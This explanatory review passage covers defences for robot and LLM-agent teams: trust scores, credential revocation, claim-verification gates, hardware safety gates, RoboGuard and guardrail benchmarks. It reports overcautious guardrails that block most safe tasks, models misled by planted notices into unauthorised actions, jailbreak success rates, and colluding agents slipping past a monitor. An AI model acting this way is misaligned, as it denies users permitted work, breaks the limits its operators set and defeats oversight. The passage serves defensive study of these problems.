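A drone can start sending false messages after it has been admitted to the team, or an attacker can take it over. SHIELD therefore keeps adjusting the trust between drones, quarantines those that behave inconsistently, and refers only ambiguous cases to a human operator.

These decisions depend on vacuity, a measure of how little evidence a judgement rests on. In the usual definition, for *K* possible answers and *E* units of evidence in total,

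vacuity = *K* / (*K* + *E*).

Suppose a drone must decide whether a road is blocked or open. With no evidence, vacuity is 2/2, or 1. With 18 units of evidence, it is 2/20, or 0.1. It is 0.1 even if nine units support each answer, because vacuity measures how little evidence there is, not whether the evidence conflicts.

Wasif and colleagues simulated surveillance missions with six kinds of attack, including false satellite signals, malware and Byzantine behaviour. SHIELD detected over 80% of the compromised drones and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of the others. Mission success improved by up to 60% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 80%), and human interventions fell by 53%.

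The false alarms could still weaken a team. In a swarm of 32 drones with four compromised, a detection rate of 80% would catch about three of the four, and a false-alarm rate of 15% would flag about four of the 28 honest drones. At those limits, the swarm would quarantine more honest drones than compromised ones. In a small mixed team, a wrongly quarantined robot might be the only one able to see over a wall.

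An attacker can also earn trust before lying. Abasıkeleş Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, describes insiders in vehicle networks that report trivial events correctly, then lie about dangerous ones. They also give false feedback about other vehicles. The proposal makes rewards and penalties depend on how serious the event is, so many correct reports about light traffic should not outweigh a false report about a crash.

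*Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) uses other drones' records to deal with drones that behave well only temporarily. A manager admits drones with high trust scores and rejects those with low ones. In uncertain cases, the manager combines neighbouring drones' records of past dealings with the drone. This helps only if the neighbours have dealt with that drone before and are honest.

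A drone that has just arrived from another country has no history with the team, and software trained on another drone model may flag its normal flying as abnormal. The team loses much of the drone's help if it starts with low trust, but a high starting score can let an insider do harm before the score falls.

### Removing a robot that is out of range

Once a team knows that an enemy has captured a drone, the other robots have to stop accepting that drone's certificate. Lassfolk and Kari consider it easy to add a check against a list of banned drones, but harder to decide who may put a drone on the list. If any ally could do so, a compromised one could ban healthy drones, but if only one could, the others would depend on its judgement and its radio link. Sending updates to the list also uses battery power and breaks radio silence. Butler and colleagues call for a system of identity tags and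 keys for individual drones, which would help to identify the drone but not settle who may ban it.

NC2S leaves the decision to the commander. If a vehicle is captured, the commander asks the certificate authority for a new list of cancelled certificates and broadcasts it. Each robot that receives the list checks it, passes it on, and closes any connection to a robot whose certificate is listed. The commander can also cancel a single permission without expelling its holder. A robot that the list doesn't reach will keep trusting the captured one.

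Expiry times limit this danger because a credential eventually stops working even if the cancellation never arrives, but they can also shut out the rightful operator. Suppose the commander issues credentials that last ten minutes and then loses contact with a control station. The station's link to its vehicle may still work perfectly, but the vehicle should stop accepting the station's commands when the credential expires. Longer-lasting credentials would keep the vehicle under control during the outage, but they would also give a thief the same extra time to use a stolen one.

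Cancelling a sender's access does not undo the orders it has already sent. Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps its order and drives on to the last point the fleet control has released. If the carrier in the factory example lost its connection after receiving the order to cross bay 4, a correction from the fleet control could not reach it. The fleet control could limit how far the carrier would go by releasing only a short stretch of the route at a time, but the carrier would then stop more often when the connection was poor.

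## How can a robot check a teammate's claim before acting on it?

A robot can check a teammate's claim by finding out where it came from, how old it is and whether anything besides the sender's word supports it. Huang and colleagues (August 2026) propose the Claim Provenance and Verification (CPV) Gate, a program that examines the claim itself. In a small test against the outsider and insider attacks described earlier, the gate cut the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%.

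### Inside the CPV Gate

The gate checks each message before another robot or the planner uses it. It identifies the type of claim and looks for supporting evidence, which can be a local inspection or information the planner has already verified. It then marks the claim as verified, unverified, contradictory or "requires local check".

The researchers tested the gate in "annotate mode", in which it never blocks a message. It passes on verified messages unchanged and adds a warning in front of all others, even contradicted ones. The warning states what the claim does not prove, for example that an area is clear or that someone has approved an action. The receiver's language model reads the warning and the claim, then decides what to do.

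In peer dialogue and planner-first dialogue, the gate checks the messages robots send one another. It does not check the opening plan in planner-first dialogue. In the planner-in-the-loop design, the gate checks the robots' feedback before it reaches the planner.

### Six settings, one language model

Huang and colleagues tested one task for each arrangement, with both kinds of attacker. They ran each setting three times, always using Qwen3 with safety rules in its prompt. The slots in the table are the specific violations they listed for each task.

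| Arrangement and task | Attacker | Violation rate, no gate | Violation rate, gate | Slots violated, no gate | Slots violated, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% | 16 | 8 |
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Insider | 100% | 55.6% | 15 | 10 |
| Planner-first, air-ground patrol | Outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% | 21 | 9 |
| Planner-first, air-ground patrol | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% | 16 | 13 |
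| Planner-in-the-loop, item matching | Outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6 | 2 |
| Planner-in-the-loop, item matching | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% | 7 | 3 |

The headline figures of 70.0% and 36.6% are averages of the six rates. The gate helped more against outsiders than against insiders. Violated slots fell from 43 to 19 with outsiders and from 38 to 26 with insiders.

Two of the twelve rates look too high. The other ten equal the number of violated slots divided by 18 or 24. By the same calculation, the rates for the warehouse patrol without the gate should be 88.9% and 83.3%, not 93.3% and 100%. The paper does not explain the difference. With the lower figures, the average without the gate would be 66.4%, so the gate's benefit would be slightly smaller.

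Huang and colleagues do not report testing the gate on a team without an attacker, so it is unclear how often it would delay legitimate work. They also do not report how much delay it adds or how much computation it needs.

### Why did so many violations remain?

The most obvious reason is that the gate only warns. A robot that reads "this claim is unverified" followed by "aisle 7 is clear" can still drive into aisle 7. False claims also kept spreading. In the warehouse patrol with an insider, the claim reappeared downstream in 38.9% of cases with the gate on, compared with none with it off. The researchers suggest that a robot may repeat a claim and mark it as unverified, which would be harmless as long as the next robot keeps the caveat.

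The gate also warned very often, in 518 of its 610 decisions (85%) across the six settings. These were attack runs, so many of the messages were false, but warning about most messages does little to help a model choose between them. Only 18 claims were marked as contradictory.

Another 189 messages got the label "requires local check", all in the two patrols with an insider. The label shows the receiver that local evidence is missing, but it does not dispatch a robot to check.

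The remaining 92 messages counted as verified and carried no warning. Huang and colleagues do not report how many of these were false. The insider on the air-ground patrol had the highest share of verified messages, 37 of 144, and the gate helped least there. This could mean the gate verified some false claims, but the data are too limited to tell.

The choice of language model probably matters too. Jiao, Liao and Sun (*LaunderBench*, 2026) gave 12 models sets of web pages that repeated one claim and all traced back to the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 of 100 cases. It still did so in 22 of 30 cases when the researchers showed it which page cited which, but never when they told it that the source was weak. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made no such mistakes even without help. A newer model might therefore respond better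 to the gate's warnings than Qwen3 did, although writing an answer is a different task from controlling a robot.

### How do safety prompts compare?

The prompt already contained safety rules when the gate was tested, so the gate's effect is in addition to theirs. In the paper's main experiments, the rules alone reduced Qwen3's violations in the same six settings by 22%, from 34.0 to 26.6 slots per run. In the smaller test, adding the gate reduced violations by a further 44%.

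The rules did almost nothing against the outsider on the two patrols. On the warehouse patrol, the robots violated 5.6 of 6 slots with or without the rules, and on the air-ground patrol, the rules reduced violations only from 9 to 8.8 of 9 slots. The gate cut violations by at least half on both patrols. These results fit Huang and colleagues' conclusion that such rules add no evidence to a teammate's report.

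Adding safety rules did not make the models worse at formatting or ordinary collaboration. Huang and colleagues also scored the models on these two measures, and both scores rose by less than half a point when they added the rules.

Software agents show a similar pattern. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on a coding task in which one agent was compromised. A safety prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 64%, a difference within statistical error. A separate model that judged each action before it was carried out reduced the rate to 12%.

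### Keeping the evidence attached to the claim

A warning about a claim is useful only if it stays with the claim when the claim is passed on. In one of Jiao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o correctly labeled 97 of 100 weakly sourced claims. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to three.

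Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through chains of five small language models. When each model received only the previous model's text, 62.7% of claims kept their original meaning to the end of chains that used one model throughout, compared with 31.3% in a chain of five different models. This is a concern for teams of robots from several makers, but the researchers tried only one order of models, so one weak model could explain much of the drop.

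When claims were passed on with their source, evidence, support status and history, 97.0% kept their meaning in the single-model chains. The models copied all of these fields correctly in 84% to 94% of cases. Ordinary software can copy fields without errors, so a robot team would do better to use it for this than a language model. None of this shows whether a claim is true, because a false claim would also arrive intact.

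### A handoff from a drone to a ground robot

Suppose a drone reports that aisle 7 of a warehouse is clear and asks a ground robot to enter. This hypothetical example combines mechanisms from several studies.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes two checks in a protocol for messages between software agents. First, each claim must include records from a log that the sending agent cannot alter, and the receiver marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. The sender's own report never counts as proof. Second, each permission must trace back to a recorded human approval, and an agent that passes a permission on can narrow it but not broaden it.

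Borghoff and colleagues propose other checks in a design they simulated with two drones and a ground vehicle. In this system, a conclusion keeps the time of the observation it is based on, not the time when the software reached it. The human authorisation for a mission must name the same target as the evidence, and both must be valid at the same moment.

The drone's message would carry these fields:

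| Field | Example | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Drone 2, with its signature | Certificates, as in SROS2 |
| Type and scope | An observation of the whole of aisle 7, and a request to enter it | Huang and colleagues |
| Time of observation | 10:00:00 | Borghoff and colleagues |
| Evidence | A reference to the camera image | Huang and colleagues, Ghosh |
| Authority | A supervisor's permission for ground robot 1 to enter aisle 7 until 10:15 | Borghoff and colleagues, Ghosh |
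| Expiry | 10:00:10 | Borghoff and colleagues |

The ground robot makes the quick checks first, as Lassfolk and Kari's friend-or-foe design does:

1. **Author.** It verifies the signature and certificate, as in SROS2.
2. **Age.** It compares its clock with the time of observation and the expiry time, using Borghoff and colleagues' rule about timestamps.
3. **Authority.** It confirms that the permission comes from someone entitled to give it, names this robot and this aisle, and is still valid. This combines Ghosh's chain of permissions with Borghoff and colleagues' matching rule.
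4. **Evidence.** It looks for support that does not come from drone 2, such as a fixed camera or its own view from the entrance. The CPV Gate's "requires local check" label calls for this kind of support, and *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* likewise treats a reading as provisional until another robot has measured the same place.
5. **Age again.** It repeats the second check just before moving, because the report may have expired while the robot was looking for evidence.

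### Three messages that should fail

| Message | Author | Age | Authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale report | Passes | Fails | | |
| False report from a valid drone | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails only if another source disagrees |
| Approval from a robot without authority | Passes | Passes | Fails | |

In the first case, the drone loses its connection after photographing the aisle, and the message arrives at 10:00:40. The signature is valid, but the report expired half a minute earlier, so the robot rejects it. This works only if the message keeps its original timestamp. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, two later steps gave their output a new timestamp, so a confirmed threat could be based on evidence already about two seconds old and still be valid for the full ten seconds. The researchers call the fix simple but left it for later.

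A report can also become false before it expires. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in ten seconds, which is far enough to enter the aisle. In a test, Ghosh's protocol accepted 10 of 712 false messages for a similar reason. All ten cited a real event that a later event had invalidated, such as a software test that passed before the code changed.

In the second case, the drone is a genuine team member, but either its camera software has missed a person or an attacker controls the drone. The first three checks find nothing wrong. If the ground robot's own camera shows someone in the aisle, the robot stays out. If it can see only the first few metres, it has to wait for another view or ask a person. Examining the drone's image again could reveal an honest mistake, but an attacker who controls the drone could send a fake or old image.

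In the third case, the aisle is clear and the report is fresh, but the approval comes from another ground robot, which isn't authorized to open aisles. The receiver therefore rejects the approval, even though entering would have been safe. A drone with permission to survey the aisle cannot turn that permission into permission for another robot to enter, because under Ghosh's rules a permission can only become narrower.

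### The price of suspicion

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured how defences against malicious messages affect cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents and sent one agent an instruction intended to cause an explosion. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

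One study tested two kinds of defence. One gave agents a general instruction to watch for suspicious messages. The other, called a "vaccine", gave each agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Both had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active one, in which it also alerts the others.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
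|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer on average, but the agents also refused many more harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of these requests without a defence and 16.7% with the active instruction. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instructions reduced both safety and cooperation. The vaccines barely reduced acceptance of harmless requests, so the trade-off between safety and cooperation is not inevitable.

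Huang and colleagues' safety rules did not reduce their collaboration score either. This may be because the rules set specific limits, such as a robot's zone, while Peigné and colleagues' instructions encouraged general suspicion. But the two studies measured cooperation differently, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of working well together.

Hagag and colleagues instead measured how much work the agents completed. One defence used a separate model to summarise untrusted text before the main model saw it, which reduced the share of coding problems solved by 9.2 percentage points even with no attacker. The monitor, which judged each action, wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried another way and solved about as many problems as before. Making the monitor less strict reduced its false blocks from 27 to 3 but raised the attack's success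 rate from 12% to 30%.

Trying again causes more problems for a robot. A ground robot waiting at an aisle may block others, a hovering drone drains its battery, and a robot that rejects a genuine warning may hit someone. Liu and colleagues list the conflict between real-time limits and thorough checks of meaning as an open problem for robots that use such models.

The laboratory attack was also easier to recognise than a false report would be. An order to mix dangerous chemicals is strange, and the vaccines showed agents refusing other strange orders. "Aisle 7 is clear" is an ordinary message that a robot may receive many times a day. But a robot can sometimes go and check the aisle, which the laboratory agents could not do.

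Evidence also takes time to send. A message in Ghosh's protocol takes about a millisecond to verify, but with one claim it is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes long. The army radio in Rebolo and colleagues' tests carried about 5 kilobits per second, so the message would take roughly 7 to 10 seconds to arrive. The drone's report about aisle 7 could expire before it arrived. A robot team would need a shorter format or a faster link.

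### When only one robot can see

Teams often use a drone because it can see what the other robots cannot. A ground robot that accepted only claims it could confirm itself would gain little from the drone.

Agreement from other robots does not help if they are repeating the drone's report. The receiver needs to count separate observations rather than messages, which the author and evidence fields make possible. Collusion would still be a problem. In Hagag and colleagues' coding task, the monitor that worked well against one compromised agent made no difference against two colluding agents, because each agent's actions looked harmless.

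A tamper-proof log on the drone could prove that its camera took a certain picture at a certain time, but not that the aisle was empty. Ghosh points out that the protocol cannot prove absence, because the sender chooses which records to show. A compromised drone could send a genuine picture of the empty half of the aisle and leave out the half with people in it. The ground robot could reduce this risk by choosing which part the drone must photograph and when, but that would not help if an attacker controlled the camera.

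Other defences respond to a sender's behaviour over time. *SoK* describes blocklists that robots build from observed misbehaviour and accusations, and token systems that reduce a harmful robot's influence. These can limit repeated false reports, but the first one may still send a robot into an occupied aisle.

The evidence a team requires could also depend on what a claim would make a robot do. A robot could stop on an unconfirmed report that an aisle is blocked, but need a second source confirming that the aisle is clear before entering at normal speed. Without a second source, it could move slowly to a point where its own sensors can check the aisle. An attacker could still keep robots idle with false warnings, just as the false report of a leaking fridge kept the kitchen robot idle.

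## What stops an unsafe command that has passed every check on messages?

An independent safety gate on the robot can stop such a command. The gate sits between the planner and the motors and compares each command with a few fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle. It relies on the robot's own sensors, so the check does not depend on who sent the command. The gate should block an order that would fly a drone into a wall, whether the order is genuine or forged.

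Borghoff and colleagues put such a gate into Guarded Swarms, their design with expiring messages and human authorisation. In November 2026 they published tests of the first working version, run in simulation with two drones and one ground vehicle, using ROS 2 and PX4's real autopilot software. The three vehicles guard a stretch of coast and have to intercept a small drone that flies in from the sea.

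### From a radar reading to a mission

The software passes tokens from one step to the next. A token is a message with a type, a timestamp and a time to live. Each step produces a new token only if it has the right input tokens and they are recent enough.

| Step | What it needs | What it produces | Time to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A radar, radio or camera observation | A label, such as "possible drone" | 4 s |
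| Candidate | Radar and radio labels that agree, at most 3 s apart | A candidate target | 4 s |
| Confirmation | A candidate and a camera label, at most 3 s apart | A confirmed threat | 10 s |
| Release | A confirmed threat and a human authorisation for the same target, both still valid | A mission | 10 s |
| Dispatch | A mission | An interception task for the nearest drone and an observation task for the ground vehicle | |

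The human authorisation lasts 15 seconds. The release step does not use it up, so the system can issue the mission again whenever the camera reconfirms the threat. A control program on each vehicle turns the vehicle's task into flight or driving commands. Every task also carries a record that traces it back to the original observations and the person who authorised the mission.

The system produced a mission in all 20 normal runs, on average 12.2 seconds after the first observation. Most of that time passed while the intruder flew into range of the different sensors. None of it was human decision time, because a program played the human supervisor and approved immediately.

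The researchers then tested three kinds of bad or missing evidence, with 20 runs for each:

| Problem | Last step completed | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| The radio label says "likely civilian traffic" and contradicts the radar | Interpretation | 0 of 20 |
| The camera's confirmation arrives too late | Candidate | 0 of 20 |
| The supervisor refuses authorisation | Confirmation | 0 of 20 |

When the supervisor refused, the software confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run and still did not act. These 60 runs show that the software follows its own rules in one scenario, but they only loosely limit how often it might fail, because 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%.

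The same rules can stop the team from responding to a real intruder. The camera is fixed to one drone and has a narrow view. In 40 runs, the intruder came from the far east or from behind. Radar and radio detected it every time, but the camera never did, so no mission followed. Switching off the radar, the radio detector or the camera also prevented every mission. An attacker who can jam or blind one of these sensors could therefore keep the team idle without forging anything.

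### How long can the supervisor take to decide?

Every run still produced a mission when the supervisor program waited up to 10 seconds before approving, but none did when it waited 20 seconds. The intruder was in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, and the last confirmation stayed valid for another 10, so an authorisation that arrived after about 18.5 seconds had no valid threat to match.

A longer time to live would give the supervisor more time, but vehicles might then act on older evidence. A short one puts the supervisor under time pressure, which makes people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, according to an experiment by Hermanns and Teubner that Borghoff and colleagues cite. Asking for approval more often also has drawbacks. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that robots that defer to people too readily can overwhelm their operators and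 add delay.

The supervisor's decision matters most when an attacker forges the sensor reports. In another test, the researchers switched off the real sensing programs and sent the software forged radar, radio and camera reports of a target that did not exist. The forged reports agreed with one another, so the software confirmed a threat in all 20 runs. It produced a mission in all ten runs where the supervisor approved and in none of the ten where the supervisor refused.

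This test shows that the software obeys a refusal, but not that a person would know when to refuse. A real supervisor would probably see the same forged reports as the software, and would need another source, such as a phone call to the radar station, to find out that the sky was empty.

### A forged mission and a compromised control program

The safety gate depends on a "safety board", which in the simulation is a separate program for each vehicle. It reads the vehicle's distance sensor, tilt and battery level, and receives no mission messages. The board vetoes the command if any reading breaches its limit, which by default means an obstacle closer than 1.5 metres, a tilt of more than 30 degrees or a battery level below 15%.

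A drone's distance limit has to include room to brake. At 5 metres per second, the simulated drone stopped about 4 metres after the veto, so the researchers set the drones' limit to 10 metres, which should leave about 6 metres to spare. A drone flying twice as fast and braking equally hard would need roughly four times the distance, or 16 metres, and would hit the obstacle.

In the first attack, the researchers sent a forged mission straight to the dispatch program, skipping the human authorisation. The ROS 2 messages in this set-up had no authentication, so the program accepted the mission and sent the nearest drone towards a building. In the second attack, the drone's own control program was compromised. It flew the drone at a building and ignored the veto.

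They ran each attack with two ways of applying the veto. In the original design, the board sent its verdict to the control program, which was supposed to hold the drone in place. In the revised design, a separate gate between the control program and the autopilot forwarded only commands the board had approved.

| Attack | What applied the veto | Collisions | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged mission | Control program | 0 of 10 | Stopped 6.2 m from the building |
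| Forged mission | Independent gate | 0 of 10 | Stopped 6.3 m from the building |
| Compromised control program | Control program | 10 of 10 | Hit the building at 4.9 m/s |
| Compromised control program | Independent gate | 0 of 10 | Stopped 5.9 m from the building |

The last two rows used the same board with the same limits. About 18 unsafe commands per run reached the autopilot without the gate, and none did with it. Ten runs are enough to rule out chance here, since the 95% intervals for the collision rate don't overlap (72–100% without the gate, 0–28% with it).

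A veto therefore has to be enforced outside the component it restrains. The original design stopped every forged mission when the control program was uncompromised. Its weakness appeared only when the researchers compromised that program, which was supposed to obey the veto. Laflamme warned of a similar weakness in a commercial robot, the Unitree G1, whose collision detection an attacker could turn off.

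### Stopping the clock

The safety board also blocks commands when its sensor readings are too old, and it uses a clock to measure their age. When the researchers held the clock at zero, the board blocked every command in all ten runs, so the vehicle never left the ground even though the sensors were working. An attacker who could do this to a whole fleet would keep it grounded.

Freezing the clock at a plausible time caused the opposite problem. In a separate test of the board alone, the researchers stopped the sensors from sending new readings. The board detected this after about five seconds when its clock was running, but with the clock frozen it never did and kept using the last readings as if they were new. A drone could then fly towards a wall while its board still used a distance measured in open air. Even with the clock frozen, the board did respond to a new reading that showed an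 obstacle, because comparing a distance with a limit doesn't require a clock.

Borghoff and colleagues suggest giving the board its own timer that no other program can change. In an early version of their system, some programs accidentally used the computer's clock while the sensors used simulated time, so every reading looked old and the whole fleet froze.

### Why did two drones collide?

Two of the drones collided during development, with no attacker involved. As designed, the system had reissued a valid mission each time the camera reconfirmed the target. The dispatch program was supposed to ignore repeats, but it identified them by mission number. Each reissued mission had a new number, so the program chose the nearest drone again each time. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, and both drones flew to the same point.

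The safety boards were running but did not prevent the crash. Each drone's only distance sensor was a laser beam pointing forwards. One drone started at a height of 12 metres and the other at 20, and they met at 15, so neither was in the other's beam. After the impact, the tilt limit triggered a veto, but the resulting order to hold position could not right an overturned drone.

The researchers fixed the dispatch program by making it recognise the target instead of the mission number. They also concluded that a real safety board needs to sense obstacles in every direction and act directly on the motors. Checks on the messages would not have helped, because the evidence was genuine and the mission was authorised.

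### A gate on the same computer

In the simulation, the gate, the safety board and the control programs all run on one computer and exchange messages through the same middleware. An attacker who took over that computer could change all of them. The experiments show that the gate works when the attacker has taken over only the control program, but they cannot show that it would still work if the attacker took over the whole computer.

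Sharing a computer also affects timing. The board was tested by itself in five runs. It blocked every unsafe command in four of them but let one of 400 through in the fifth. It took about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to react to a nearby obstacle.

For a real vehicle, Borghoff and colleagues propose an analogue board between the flight controller and the motors. Its circuits would compare voltages with fixed thresholds and run no software that an attacker could infect. Separate circuits would limit thrust, tilt, distance, current and temperature, and any one could intervene. The board would also have an emergency stop and a radio signal whose loss makes the vehicle land or shut down. Borghoff and colleagues expect the circuits to react in microseconds.

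They have not published tests of this board. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) makes a related proposal to move some of the coordination rules, such as expiry times and the need for human authorisation, onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The paper presents this as a concept, without a prototype or measurements.

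### Simplex

The idea of guarding a complex system with a simple one is much older than language models. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A decision module monitors the machine's state, and a simple safety controller takes over if the machine is about to breach a safety limit. Engineers have to verify only the decision module and the safety controller, which are both simple. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to let engineers safely test and update new controllers on critical systems. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its uses.

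Simplex replaces a dangerous command with a safe one, while the Guarded Swarms gate mostly just stops the vehicle. Stopping suits a slow ground vehicle or a drone that can hover, but a fast aircraft needs a manoeuvre instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose safety controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up to keep it from hitting the ground.

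Borghoff and colleagues argue that Simplex and similar methods are exposed to the same attacks as the rest of the system because they are built in software. This is true of early versions, but Mohan and colleagues describe a later one that runs the safety controller and decision module on a separate FPGA. Guarded Swarms itself has so far run only in software.

Mohan and colleagues also used the separate chip to look for malware. The control programs they studied take almost the same time to run in every cycle, so extra code changes the timing. On a test machine that balances a pole, they could detect a change of 0.6 microseconds. The method suits a motor controller, but probably not an LLM planner, whose response time varies far more.

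Engineers still propose Simplex for machines that use AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to limit what a learned controller may do, without having to verify the controller itself. In principle, a company could then replace its planner with a newer model and keep the same safety case. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cautions that a widely used way of certifying such gates does not keep the safety case independent of the planner.

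### RoboGuard

A distance limit cannot express a rule such as "do not block an emergency exit", because whether a robot is blocking an exit depends on its position and surroundings. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues designed RoboGuard for such rules (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). It checks an LLM's plan before the robot carries it out.

1. An engineer writes general rules, such as not harming people, and describes the robot's functions.
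2. A second LLM reads the rules and the robot's current map and writes specific constraints. It never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot talk it out of the rules.
3. Conventional software compares the plan with the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the software returns a plan that satisfies them.

The constraints are written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. If there is a person in region 2, for example, one constraint might be "never go to region 2". The plan has to satisfy all of them together:

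*φ*(safe) = *φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₂ ∧ … ∧ *φₙ*,

where ∧ means "and". Ravichandran and colleagues prove that step 3 always returns a plan that satisfies *φ*(safe). The proof does not cover step 2, where the LLM may leave out a constraint. In some tests, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

The researchers tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The tests covered seven harmful tasks, such as finding the worst place for a bomb or running into a person. A program that searches for effective jailbreaks succeeded in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the program had access to RoboGuard's internal state and could adapt to it, the success rate was 5.2%. On a real Clearpath Jackal robot, all 35 attempts succeeded without RoboGuard. With RoboGuard, none did, and the robot still completed every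 safe task.

RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In the test with the Jackal, it produced no constraint against hitting a person until the robot had found the person and added them to the map. This is a particular problem for a team that shares a map, because a teammate's false report that a corridor is empty could prevent RoboGuard from ever producing the constraint. RoboGuard would then approve an unsafe plan, and its proof would remain valid. A distance sensor on the robot could still detect the person.

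### An independent comparison

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RoboGuard with five other safeguards in a household simulator. The study applied five kinds of jailbreak to 300 dangerous instructions, with GPT-4o as the planner. The table shows how often the harm happened in the simulator and how long each safeguard took on a safe task. For the two safeguards that can check either the instruction or the plan, it gives the results for checking the instruction's text.

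| Safeguard | How it decides | Harmful outcomes | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules, before each action | 35.6% | 0.0 s |
| RoboGuard | Constraints from an LLM, before the plan starts | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Trained classifier | 20.1% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier | 19.7% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Debate between several LLMs | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
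| RoboSafe | LLM reasoning, before each action | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it blocked 91% of safe tasks. With RoboSafe, robots completed 11.3% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without any safeguard. AgentSpec barely affected safe tasks but prevented the least harm.

RoboGuard halved the harm here, a much weaker result than in its designers' tests. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the household instructions covered ten kinds of danger, including fire, electric shock and poisoning, while the designers' seven tasks were mostly about a mobile robot's movements.

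Harmful outcomes rose from about 20% to 28.6% for Llama Guard and 32.4% for EMBGuard when the two classifiers also received the robot's camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen makes a dangerous instruction look harmless.

A composite ranking of the safeguards stayed the same when DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced GPT-4o, an old model, as the planner. All the attacks came through the user's instruction to a single robot, so the results do not show how the safeguards would handle a false report from a teammate.

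Response time also limits where each safeguard can be used. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 38 metres in the 7.6 seconds that RoboGuard takes, so RoboGuard can review a plan before take-off but is too slow to stop the drone in an emergency. The Guarded Swarms gate took effect within about a tenth of a second but has no rule about emergency exits, so a robot could use both safeguards.

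### Filming a patient or handing over the wrong item

Some harmful actions breach no physical limit, such as filming in a private area in Huang and colleagues' hospital task or giving an item to the wrong carrier in their item-matching task. A robot can do either while level, fully charged and well away from every obstacle, so a safety board that measures only tilt, charge and distance to obstacles would not stop it.

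Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, propose a second gate for these cases. In their example, a hospital robot has to take a package of medicine to Station 101. On the way, it reads a printed notice through its camera saying that all packages should go to Station 103. The route to Station 103 is safe, but nobody with authority has changed the destination.

Before the robot starts, the operator signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. The gate compares every action with this list. Text from a camera can influence what the planner proposes, but it cannot change the signed destination. An action goes ahead only if it passes both gates:

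execute = authorised ∧ safe.

Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 actions that were physically safe but outside the signed mission, such as using the wrong object or entering the wrong area. They chose the actions to pass a safety gate, and all 11 did when it was the only check. Adding the authorisation gate blocked all 11 and still let the robot perform all seven legitimate actions in the test.

They also tried to mislead two language models with false notices and similar text. In 240 attempts, the models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed 23 of these, and Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, proposed the other 86. Claude resisted most kinds of attack, but in one set of ten attempts to make it swap the approved object for another, it proposed the swap every time.

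A gate like this might also have stopped the forged mission in Guarded Swarms. The drone did not check the supervisor's authorisation itself, so a mission that skipped the release step still sent it towards a building. If the drone had required the supervisor's signature, it could have rejected the mission and stayed where it was. Nobody has tested the two designs together, and Chepuri and Srivastava have not connected theirs to a simulator or a robot.

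The gate checks a description of each action, and the description can be wrong. If the robot's positioning system reports Room 101 when the robot is in Room 103, the gate may approve a delivery to the wrong room. If the camera mistakes one package for another, the robot could hand over the wrong medicine with a valid authorisation. The gate also enforces whatever the operator signed, including a mistake or a permission that is too broad.

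A narrow mission gives more protection but is harder to write for a job with many unknowns. A hospital can list its delivery stations in advance, but a rescue team doesn't know whom its robots will find. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions beforehand, such as stopping or returning to a safe place. For any other action outside the mission, the robot would have to wait for a person to sign a new mission.
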